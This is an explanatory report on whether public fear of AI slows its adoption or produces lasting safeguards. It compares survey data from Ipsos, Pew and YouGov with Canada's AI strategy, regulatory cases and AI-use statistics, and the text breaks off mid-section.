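# When public fear of AI slows its adoption and when it produces lasting safeguards

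## How fear of AI can lead to less use, to new laws, or to both

Opinion surveys in many countries have found public fear of artificial intelligence (AI), including worry about chatbots, automated decisions and the computer systems behind them. This fear may lead people, firms and towns to hold back from the technology. It may also lead governments to pass binding laws or create regulators to make AI safer. Fear can lead to one of these results, both or neither.

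In June 2026 many Canadians feared AI, and it was not yet clear whether their fear would lead to less use, new laws or both. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government released on 4 June under the name AI for All, reported that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. About 36 per cent of Canadians thought AI harmful to society, 34 per cent thought it good, and half regarded it as a threat to humanity. The government treated this distrust chiefly as an obstacle to use. It reasoned that AI's benefits come from using it and that people will not use what they do not trust, so "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints". It set a target of 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent.

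In an Angus Reid Institute poll cited by the technology critic Paris Marx in the newsletter Disconnect, 68 per cent of Canadians wanted strict regulation of AI even if it slowed development. Yet the government had no plans for a law specific to AI, as the law professor Michael Geist pointed out in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), and relied on privacy and online-safety bills to build trust. Ignacio Cofone, who teaches the regulation of AI at Oxford, argued in Policy Options (2026) that the protections in the government's AI strategy would make Canadians feel safe enough to use AI, which is different from protecting them. People in any country can feel safe without being protected. The question is when fear produces safeguards that keep working after public attention moves on, and when it only makes people use AI less.

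### What the terms cover

Fear here includes the feelings of people who tell pollsters that AI products make them "nervous" or that they are "more concerned than excited". These people can also be enthusiastic about AI, or use it at work every day. Ipsos' fifth annual international survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that AI makes almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous, and that many people are both.

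Adoption means use of AI by people, firms or public bodies, and the rate depends on whose use is counted. Statistics Canada found that 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or provide services in the year to mid-2025. The government puts the rate at about 8 per cent for small and medium-sized businesses and 37 per cent for individuals.

A safeguard here means a binding rule or public body intended to reduce harm from AI. Promises, voluntary codes and refusals to use AI do not count. Canada's planned Trusted AI certificate does not count either, because companies need not apply for it. The same is true of restraint that companies choose for themselves. Chris McGuire wrote in *The Coming AI Backlash*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the leading US laboratories were keeping their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse,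 but that nothing obliged them to.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, which is separate from the opinion they give pollsters about it. McGuire reports that 46 per cent of American voters held negative views of AI and 26 per cent positive ones, yet AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the issues that mattered most to them. Politicians can safely ignore even a widely held opinion if nobody votes on it. Salience can also jump when a sudden, widely reported harm pushes an issue onto the agenda, which political scientists call a focusing event. Canada may have had one. Laura Osman (2026) of the business news site The Logic wrote that the dangers of AI came to the fore there after reports that the gunman in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had held troubling conversations with ChatGPT.

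Two more terms recur because much of the law depends on them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer medical questions and plan a project without separate training for each. Last year's frontier models are now ordinary products. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models. Several countries have one, under varying names and with very different powers. Canada's institute tracks emerging risks, does technical research and publishes evaluations of models.

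### Four outcomes

Fear may or may not reduce use, and it may or may not produce safeguards, which gives four combinations.

- Neither. The United States at federal level came close to this in early 2026: by McGuire's account voters disliked AI, AI was driving the economy, and Washington had almost no rules for it.
- Less use only. Canadian ministers described their own country roughly this way, with low trust holding back use while the last attempt at a binding AI law lay dead.
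- Safeguards only. California has a law on the largest AI developers, which binds a handful of companies and leaves ordinary users alone.
- Both. No clear AI example exists yet, but nuclear power is the usual model, with regulators that can close a reactor and long stretches in which many countries built few new ones.

A place can move from one box to another. A country may also be in one box nationally while some of its states or towns are in another.

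Analysts at Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) that distrust of a new technology both slows its adoption and feeds calls for oversight. They saw a common cycle in cars, television and the internet, in which advocates promote the benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands intervention and policymakers respond. The account is plausible in outline, but it rests on cases where policymakers did respond, and it doesn't show how long the public must wait or how often the demand fades.

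A low adoption figure is also not enough to assign a country to "less use only", because firms may simply have no use for AI rather than fear it. The Canadian government reported that 78 per cent of firms without AI did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide, and it commented that this "is not resistance". That comment is hard to reconcile with the government's own claim that low trust is a binding constraint.

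### Three things that can slow

"Slowing AI" can mean at least three things, and fear bears on each through different people.

Fear of AI can lead individuals and firms to use it less. Millions of people make that decision separately, and no government needs to act. This effect is also the easiest to reverse, since somebody who avoids a chatbot this year may start using one the next.

Public opposition can also slow the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI models run. These need land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid, so a council or grid operator can delay one even where national policy favours it. *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy institute, cites the temporary limits on grid connections around Dublin, which grew out of worries about energy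 capacity and cost. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on building data centres until strong regulations are in place. This opposition combines fear of AI with complaints about electricity bills that any large factory would also provoke.

Public opinion least directly affects the development of the models themselves, which is done by a small number of companies, most of the leading ones American. A dentist in Manitoba who declines to use AI does not delay the next frontier model, and a county that rejects a data centre may only send it to the next county. The Tony Blair Institute goes further, arguing that frontier development will continue whatever any single country decides. That is surely true of Canada or Ireland, but much less obviously true of the United States, where most of the leading developers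 are based and where a statute could bind them.

People fear some harms that come from using AI and others that come from developing it. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. If they are right, the threat comes from developing AI, and lower use by Canadian businesses would barely reduce it. A person who fears bad medical advice from a chatbot, however, can avoid much of that risk by not asking it medical questions.

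### Five questions for any safeguard

Six cases follow: Canada, the United Kingdom, the US federal government, American communities that oppose data centres, three US states, and the European Union. The same five questions apply to each.

1. Is the safeguard in statute, that is, in a law that a legislature has passed?
2. Can a body independent of the industry demand information, test a system, impose a fine or stop a product?
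3. Does that body have money and staff?
4. Has the safeguard survived a change of government or an attempt at repeal?
5. Has anyone used it?

This yardstick was made for these comparisons and is not based on an established scale. A safeguard that does well on it counts as a durable safety institution. The yardstick has no pass mark because its questions cover different weaknesses, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

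The question about statute comes first because a leader can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while undoing a law takes a vote. Brookings noted in 2025 that President Trump had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had set guardrails for federal use of AI. Powers matter because a body that can only advise depends on the goodwill of the companies it advises. Money and staff are on the list because a government hostile to a regulator can weaken it by cutting its budget and staff without changing the law.

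Survival is the hardest to judge, because it is too early to know whether a law passed last year will last. A safeguard can also lose its force without being repealed. A national legislature can override state or provincial laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Brookings reported that in May 2025 Congress was considering a measure that would have pre-empted state AI regulations and stopped their enforcement for ten years. The Senate later removed it. A failed attempt to override a law is better evidence of the law's strength than years without a challenge.

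A legal power that nobody has used may have no effect, or companies may be obeying because it exists. The only way to tell which is true is to look at how the companies behave.

Canada has two arrangements that look alike in a press release but differ on these questions. Its AI Safety Institute does reasonably well on money, with C$50 million promised for its expansion, but badly on powers, because, as Cofone points out, it has no authority to stop a company from deploying a system. Bill C-34 does better on powers, since it would impose on chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly", as The Canadian Press reported in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). But it fails the first question because it was still before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*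 (2026).

### Is slower use a loss?

How much any of this matters depends partly on whether slower use is a bad thing, and people who study the subject disagree.

The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries that miss a major technology fall behind in productivity, investment and skills, and that the gaps compound. It cites nuclear power, where public anxiety after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, reinforced by hurried political decisions, contributed to decades of stagnation and left countries with higher emissions and less secure energy. Fear accounts for only part of that decline, because American orders for reactors had already collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. The institute supports testing, auditing, certification and redress for people whom AI systems harm, and objects mainly to bans and moratoria.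 The Canadian government projects gains from AI of 3 per cent of GDP, or nearly C$200 billion, though the government is promoting its own plan.

Others think it sensible to hold back from using AI while the rules are weak. In *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, the political scientist Wendy H. Wong (2026) wrote that embracing AI wholesale before appropriate governance exists is unwise, "if not simply irresponsible". CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that trust requires enforceable rights and remedies, which funding and voluntary schemes cannot supply. Inna Tokarev Sela, who runs an AI company, takes a milder view. In *Why public uncertainty is a defining challenge of the AI era*, written for the World Economic Forum, she argued that public anxiety is useful feedback on opaque systems and unaccountable institutions, but she also worries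 that widespread refusal would stall AI's benefits.

Much of this disagreement depends on which harms people can avoid by not using AI. People who don't use chatbots avoid harms such as leaked conversations and bad advice from a chatbot, but other uses of AI can still harm them. Cofone's example is surveillance pricing, in which a company works out how much a customer will pay and raises that customer's price accordingly. The company can infer this from data about similar people, so someone who has shared nothing can still face the higher price. Job applicants also have no say in whether an employer screens applications with an algorithm.

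Households and firms that avoid AI are only partly protected, and they lose whatever benefits it would have brought them. Both camps therefore have most reason to dislike an outcome in which people use AI less but gain no safeguards. McGuire adds a reason to worry about countries with neither reduced use nor safeguards. He argues that the longer governments put off serious policymaking, the more pressure builds, and the more likely it becomes that the eventual rules will be a rushed reaction to a crisis, too weak to protect people and still damaging to industry. He expects that pressure to make AI the most important issue in the 2028 American presidential election, although the subject was missing from Gallup's list when he wrote.

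## Which publics fear AI, and what rules they ask for

Canadians are among the most nervous about AI of the 32 publics surveyed by the polling company Ipsos, and Americans and Britons are close to them. For the 2026 edition of its annual monitor, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in March and April whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous. In Canada 67 per cent agreed, compared with 64 per cent in the United States and 62 per cent in Britain. The figure was 57 per cent in Sweden, 49 in France, 41 in Germany and 31 in Japan. The average for the 32 countries was 50 per cent.

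Ipsos runs the survey mainly through online panels. In the 2023 round, described in Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI*, it interviewed about 1,000 people in each of the larger markets and about 500 in each of the others. The margin of error is about ±3.5 points for the larger samples and ±5 points for the smaller ones. The order of Canada, the United States and Britain may be due to chance, but the gap of more than 20 points between any of them and Germany is not. The average counts every country equally, so it does not mean that half the people in those countries are nervous.

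Ipsos asks about excitement separately from nervousness. In 2025, 31 per cent of Canadians said they were excited about AI products, compared with 34 per cent of Swedes, 37 per cent of Britons, 38 per cent of Americans, 40 per cent of the French, 45 per cent of Germans and 46 per cent of Japanese (Ipsos, 2025). In India, 65 per cent were excited and 65 per cent were nervous. Across the 30 countries surveyed that year, the two scores were only weakly correlated (about −0.14), so one is a poor guide to the other. An Indian government that both promotes AI and promises protection from it may be appealing to the same people, while promotion has a much smaller audience in Canada.

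Most of the rise in nervousness happened between two rounds of the Ipsos survey, one in December 2021 and the other in May and June 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists these rounds as 2022 and 2023, and gives the Ipsos average as 39 per cent in 2022, 52 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Ipsos (2023) put the rise at 13 points in 18 months. It was 12 points among the 24 countries that took part in both rounds, so the change in the list of countries explains little of it. ChatGPT launched almost a year after the first round and could have contributed to the rise, but Ipsos held no round in between that could confirm this.

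Nervousness has barely changed since, even though AI systems have become far more capable. Governments that passed AI laws in 2024 or later were therefore not responding to a further rise in general nervousness.

### Different questions, different rankings

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a different ranking. Its *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. In Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), the United States and Italy had the highest share of adults who were more concerned than excited, at 50 per cent each, followed by Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Korea had the lowest, at 16 per cent.

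The table sets the two surveys side by side for ten countries. All figures are percentages for 2025.

| Country | Nervous (Ipsos) | Excited (Ipsos) | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64 | 31 | 45 | 40 | 64 |
| United States | 64 | 38 | 50 | 31 | 44 |
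| Britain | 61 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 57 |
| Sweden | 55 | 34 | 31 | 46 | 55 |
| France | 50 | 40 | 35 | 42 | 47 |
| Germany | 46 | 45 | 29 | 49 | 70 |
| Japan | 29 | 46 | 28 | 32 | 41 |
| Italy | 44 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 37 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 19 | 65 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 43 | 80 | 32 | 76 | 74 |

Italy is less nervous about AI than average in Ipsos' polling but ties for the most concerned in Pew's. Sweden shows the opposite pattern. Part of the difference comes from how the questions are asked. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a statement, and people tend to agree with pollsters' statements. Pew asks them to choose between concern, excitement and an equal mixture, so a Swede who is both nervous and hopeful would choose the mixture.

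Wording can change survey results even more than that. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports a 2023 survey in which 29 per cent of Britons and 23 per cent of Americans said they were nervous about AI. Ipsos found 65 and 63 per cent in the same year, more than twice as many. "Nervous" was still the most common answer in the survey that Brookings reports, so both surveys found an uneasy mood.

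The rest of the difference comes from who answers. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Ipsos' online panels in poorer countries over-represent urban, better-educated and wealthier people, and Ipsos tells readers to treat those results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. In Indonesia, 91 per cent of Ipsos' respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, while Pew found that 43 per cent of Indonesians had heard or read nothing about it.

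India's high score on both of Ipsos' questions needs the same caution. Ipsos' Indian sample, interviewed mostly face to face in 2023, covers a large part of the urban population but leaves out the countryside. Pew found that 35 per cent of Indians had heard nothing about AI and that 26 per cent gave no answer when asked how they felt about it. The share of Ipsos' Indian respondents who were nervous also fell from 58 per cent in 2023 to 51 in 2024, then rose to 65 in 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey of 47 countries has a similar weakness, since its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

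These problems matter much less for Canada, Britain, the United States and the larger members of the European Union, where Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75. These rich countries can be compared with one another fairly safely, but a ranking that includes both Canada and Indonesia compares Canada's general population with only part of Indonesia's.

### Are English-speaking countries different?

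The polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025. People in the four English-speaking ones, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, were consistently more negative about AI than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, between 31 and 36 per cent expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, against 14 to 27 per cent in the others. Ipsos has found the same pattern for several years. In its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on 2026 data, Americans were the most likely of all 32 publics surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

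Pew's figures complicate this. Australia, Canada and the United States are all near the top of its list, but so are Italy, Greece and Brazil, and Britain is only a little above the median. In YouGov's survey, by contrast, Italians were among the more optimistic publics. They gave AI a slightly positive score even for its effect on job security, while Britons gave it −56.

It is also hard to say why language would matter. The four countries are all rich and share media and much of their political argument. YouGov's nine Western countries are too few to separate these influences, and none is poor or Asian. Ipsos attributes the American mood to people already distrusting institutions and believing the economy was "rigged for the rich and powerful" when AI arrived. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not test it.

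### Does distrust of government make people nervous?

In 2025 Ipsos added a question to test one explanation for nervousness about AI. It asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and on average 54 per cent did. Singapore was highest at 81 per cent and the United States lowest at 31. Ipsos suggested that low trust could account for some of the nervousness in America. This makes sense, because people have more reason to worry about a technology if they expect nobody to police it. Canada and Britain also combine high nervousness with low trust.

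Other countries don't fit this pattern. Only 32 per cent of Japanese trusted their government on AI, yet Japan was the least nervous country. Singapore had the most trusting public, but 58 per cent of its people were nervous. Across Ipsos' 30 countries, the correlation between trust and nervousness is about 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Without Japan it is about −0.14, which is in the direction Ipsos' theory predicts but still very weak.

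Trust correlates much more strongly with excitement, at about 0.7. Pew's data fit this pattern. Across its 25 countries, the share of people more concerned than excited has a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI. Pew's question sets excitement against concern, so a country's share can be low because many people are excited rather than because few are worried. Together, the two surveys suggest that publics that trust their regulators are more enthusiastic about AI, but not that they are calmer.

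A correlation across about 30 countries cannot show whether trust makes people excited about AI, excitement makes them think well of whoever is in charge, or a growing economy produces both. Ipsos thought the economy was the most compelling explanation, since people in the most excited countries tended to expect AI to help their economies.

The sample is also only 30 countries, so any correlation between roughly −0.36 and 0.36 could easily be chance. The countries are not independent of one another either. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are neighbours, and they are the four most trusting countries and among the most excited. Without them, the correlation between trust and excitement falls from about 0.7 to 0.5.

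A pattern among countries may also not hold among the people in them. Pew's comparison of individuals is better evidence on this. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that 62 per cent of Greeks who were mainly excited about AI trusted the European Union to regulate it, against 30 per cent of those who were mainly concerned. Similar gaps appeared in most countries and for most of the regulators Pew asked about. The people most worried about AI thus often have the least trust in the bodies that would regulate it.

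### Whom people trust to make the rules

People tend to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, with national shares ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. The median was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not.

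Only a third of Germans and Canadians and a fifth of the French trusted the US government on AI. People in those countries who worry about frontier models are mostly worrying about American companies, which they don't expect the US government to control.

These answers partly reflect general political opinions. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the corresponding figures for the European Union were 61 and 17 per cent. Few respondents can have studied how either one handles AI, so their answers probably reflect how much they like the United States or the EU. Trust in a regulator may therefore fall after an election or a trade dispute even if the regulator has done nothing different.

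Measured trust also depends on the pollster. Among Canadians, 64 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively" when Pew asked, but 40 per cent trusted their government to do it "responsibly" when Ipsos asked. In Argentina, Pew's figure was the lower one, at 33 per cent against Ipsos' 61 per cent. A country may sound more trustworthy than a government, and in Argentina Pew's interviewers also reached people whom an online panel misses. It would be unwise to rely heavily on either pollster's number alone.

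### Which rules people choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people want done about AI, surveying 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country. China averaged 5.59, the United Kingdom 5.54 and the United States 5.40. Germany and Brazil were close behind, South Africa averaged 5.07, and India was lowest at 4.77.

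The next part was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented packages with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature changes the choice. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

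People picked the safety proposal about 56 times in 100, a lead of 12 percentage points over the innovation proposal. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. They favored safety in all three areas of use and in all seven countries, though in China the preference fell just short of statistical significance.

The other two preferences varied more by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted governments to write the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. People in five of the seven countries wanted international rules rather than national ones. In the two countries with the strongest AI industries, the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no preference.

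People who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more and leaned further towards safety. Older, richer and better-educated people also supported regulation more, as did people who knew more about AI. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a difference. People who distrust the government can evidently still want it to act, so low trust is a poor reason to assume that a public does not want rules.

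People who fear AI more also tend to want more rules for it, but the same pattern does not hold across countries. Chinese respondents supported regulation most in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, yet fewer than half of those in Ipsos' 2025 survey were nervous about AI. Indian respondents were among the most nervous in the Ipsos survey but supported regulation least in Lundgren and Tallberg's. The ranking of support is uncertain because Chinese respondents rated every proposal highly, which may reflect how people there use a seven-point scale. Even so, a government can face strong demand for AI rules when its public is not especially afraid.

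Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy in the United States and China does not match what citizens want, and that approaches closer to public preferences, such as the European Union's, are more likely to last. Their data support the first conclusion but do not test the second, which depends on what governments and companies do after the survey ends.

### Why agreement is cheap

Such broad support for AI rules is a reason for suspicion. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so people approved of nearly any regulation they were shown. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, an average of 79 per cent of people wanted products and services that use AI to disclose the fact, and support was at least 66 per cent in every country. Respondents could agree without accepting a higher price, a later product or a smaller budget for something else, which they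 would have to do if a government passed the rule.

The conjoint design is better in this respect because it makes people give something up, but the sacrifice is hypothetical and people did not choose very carefully. Proposals shown first won about 56 per cent of the time whatever they contained, so order affected choices nearly as much as the difference between safety and innovation. Random ordering stops this from biasing the result. About four in ten respondents, and more than half of those in India, failed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the measured preferences rather than creating them.

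The wording of the options matters at least as much. Stanford HAI reports a survey by Ipsos and Google in which people chose between "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and "protecting industries through regulation". Innovation won by 58 to 41 per cent. This time the innovation option mentioned medicine, and the regulation option protected industries, whereas in Lundgren and Tallberg's version it protected people. Lobbyists on either side can therefore quote a real poll, and a politician who wants to know what voters would accept should check how the options were worded.

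### Four fears that need different laws

A legislator who knows only that people are "nervous" about AI doesn't know which worries to address. The surveys point to at least four, and a law that deals with one may do nothing for the others.

Job losses are the most widespread fear. In each of the nine countries YouGov surveyed, the most common view, held by 45 to 66 per cent, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Far fewer workers, 16 to 27 per cent, were worried about their current job. Ipsos found the same split in 2025. It reported that 35 per cent of people expected AI to make their country's job market worse and 31 per cent expected it to make it better, while 38 per cent expected their own job to get better and 16 per cent expected it to get worse.

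The laws that would help with job losses are old ones, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and notice of redundancies, and labour ministries would run them. AI safety tests would not save anybody's job. Work is also the area where people are least sure they want the state in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people had no clear preference about whether governments or technology firms should write workplace rules, but still wanted those rules to put safety first.

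Privacy fears have a more developed legal answer, because many countries already have data-protection laws and regulators to enforce them. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, an average of 48 per cent of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The figure was 30 per cent in Canada and 29 per cent in Sweden. It was only 31 per cent in Japan, where people are less nervous about AI, so distrust of AI companies doesn't always come with nervousness about the technology. A country can respond to worries about privacy by strengthening an existing regulator, and it may never need a separate AI law.

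Ipsos reported that people in almost every country expected AI to make disinformation worse, and that AI-written news and political advertisements were among the uses that made them most uncomfortable. The popular remedy is to require labels on AI-made content, a rule that is easy to impose and explain. It works well on companies that intend to obey, but people trying to deceive voters will leave the label off. A law against disinformation therefore also needs duties on the platforms that spread it and someone to find the culprits.

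Loss of control, the fear that advanced AI could escape human direction or even destroy humanity, is the hardest of the four fears to measure. In the countries YouGov surveyed, only 9 to 16 per cent of people put AI or robots among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. But when Canadians were not asked to rank threats, half called AI a threat to humanity, according to the Canadian government's strategy. Many people seem to believe the danger exists but rank it below several others. The laws that address it apply to the few companies that build frontier models. They typically require these companies to test their models, report serious incidents and, in the strictest versions, stop when a regulator tells them to. Such laws would do little about jobs and privacy, which more voters name as worries.

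## Does fear slow the use of AI, and do rules speed it up?

Canadian ministers hold that fear keeps people from using AI and that rules which build trust will lead more people to use it. The Government of Canada wrote in its strategy that citizens, workers and institutions "will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous or harmful". The government's own figures fit this claim poorly. Canada ranks near the bottom for trust in AI and 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy, yet its rate of individual use, 37 per cent, is the 15th-highest in the world. Canadian firms do lag behind many European ones, which might mean that fear discourages firms but not individuals, or that firms might lag for some other reason.

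### Nervous countries do not use AI less

The widest comparison of individual use comes from Microsoft, which sells AI products and has an interest in showing demand for them. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product, such as ChatGPT, in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymised records from its software, then adjusts for access to devices and how much people use phones. The measure doesn't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from those who use one all day.

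Our World in Data (2026) notes in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* that the measure covers only selected websites and apps, not AI features inside other software. An accountant who uses AI only through a spreadsheet feature is therefore not counted. Some countries also have too little data for their own estimate, so they receive a regional average.

The table pairs the Ipsos nervousness figures for 2025 with AI use in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the usage figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Japanese share comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Microsoft's next quarterly report.

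| Country | Nervous about AI products, 2025 (%) | Used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64 | 37.3 |
| United States | 64 | 31.3 |
| Britain | 61 | 42.2 |
| Singapore | 58 | 63.4 |
| Sweden | 55 | 36.1 |
| France | 50 | 47.8 |
| Germany | 46 | 31.1 |
| Italy | 44 | 30.2 |
| Japan | 29 | 22.5 |

Across these nine countries, the correlation between nervousness and use is about 0.5, so the more nervous countries tend to use AI more. Without Japan, it falls to 0.2. With only nine countries, any correlation between about −0.67 and 0.67 could be due to chance. The table therefore can't show that nervousness raises use, but it also doesn't support the claim that nervousness lowers it. Ipsos' 2026 figures are within five points of its 2025 figures in seven of the nine countries, and the countries rank in the same order.

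Pew's measure of concern doesn't predict AI use any better. Across the same countries, with South Korea in place of Singapore, its correlation with use is almost zero.

Comparing individual countries is more informative than the statistics. Americans are 18 points more nervous about AI than Germans, but the two countries use it at the same rate. Use is 50 per cent higher in France than in Germany, although the French and the Germans are about equally nervous. Swedes are more nervous than average, yet they use AI at twice the world average of 17.8 per cent. Japan is the least nervous country Ipsos surveyed, but it has the lowest rate of use in the table, ranking 48th in the world.

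Excitement does not predict higher use among rich countries either. Excluding Singapore, the correlation between the share of people excited about AI and the share using it is about −0.5. Fear and excitement are probably both weak predictors of AI use, since it would be odd if excitement discouraged it.

### Income, language and the rest

Income is a much better predictor of AI use. Misra and colleagues found that use correlates strongly with GDP and is highest in developed economies. Microsoft put use at 27.5 per cent in the richer countries it groups as the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Internet access explains much of that gap, since 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Among people who are online, use is about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South, which cuts the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Digital skills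 are also higher in the North.

Enthusiasm does little to spread the use of AI without these things, as Thailand shows. Thais are among the people most excited about AI, but only 13.4 per cent of them used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). That is less than half the American rate.

Language probably explains part of Japan's low use of AI. Microsoft reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 per cent in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge in 2023, 20 points lower than in English. The gap was 9 points for GPT-4o the next year, and on a harder version of the test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people using AI then rose by 34 per cent in Japan and 43 per cent in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18 per cent worldwide, while Japanese nervousness about AI barely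 changed.

The timing fits, but the new models also improved in other ways, and Microsoft credits Japanese national policy as well. The growth has continued, and 凤凰网 reported that use had reached 24.7 per cent in Japan and 40.6 per cent in South Korea by the second quarter.

Governments can also raise use directly. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the leading countries, including Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France, invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and their own use of AI. Microsoft sells to governments, so it has an interest in saying this, and no one has separated the effects of these policies from those of wealth. Still, the policies are a more concrete possible explanation than national mood for why the French use AI more than the Germans.

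### Firms follow a different map

National fear does not seem to hold back AI generally, because countries with low use by individuals often don't have low use by firms. France ranks fifth in the world for individual use, but only 18 per cent of its firms use AI, according to figures cited by the Government of Canada. In Denmark 31 per cent of individuals used AI in early 2026, about the same as in Germany and the United States, yet 42 per cent of Danish firms with more than ten staff used it in 2025. B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026) puts the 2026 figure for firms at 59 per cent.

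A fifth of EU firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, while Austria's rate was 30 per cent, according to News.at's *Österreichs Unternehmen bei KI-Nutzung im EU-Spitzenfeld* (2026). Germany's was 26 per cent. The Canadian government puts the rate in the leading Nordic countries, including Sweden, at between 29 and 42 per cent, so Sweden also combines above-average nervousness with high use by firms.

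Part of the gap between Canada and Europe comes from what the statisticians count. The EU's figure of 20 per cent excludes firms with fewer than ten staff, while Statistics Canada's 12 per cent includes much smaller firms. Statistics Canada also counts only AI used to produce goods or provide services, so it excludes a firm that uses AI only for its own bookkeeping. Comparing the two figures therefore exaggerates Canada's lag, by an unknown amount.

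AI use depends heavily on firm size. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country it examined. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts use at 83 per cent among Finnish firms with at least 100 staff, compared with 55 per cent overall. A country with many very small firms will therefore tend to have a low rate of AI use, whatever its people think of the technology.

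Industry mix affects national AI use less than one might expect. In Finland, 96 per cent of firms in publishing, content production and computer services used AI. If ten of every hundred Finnish firms moved into that sector from other sectors and used AI at the same rate as the firms already there, the national rate would rise by only four or five points. That would account for some of the difference between two neighbouring European countries, but not for the gap between Denmark and the EU average.

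The speed of adoption also suggests that fear isn't the main thing slowing it. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15 to 59 per cent in three years, and the Finnish share rose 17 points in a single year. In YouGov's polling, Danes are less negative about AI than people in English-speaking countries, which fits the idea that a calm public helps. But public attitudes don't change fast enough to explain a fourfold rise in three years, and nervousness about AI has been flat in most countries since 2023.

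### Why firms say they hold back

The strategy's best-known figure on this is that 78 per cent of Canadian firms without AI see no benefit in it for what they sell. It seems to come from Statistics Canada's quarterly Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, which has asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next year for their reasons. That group is narrower than all non-users because it leaves out firms that plan to start using AI within the year.

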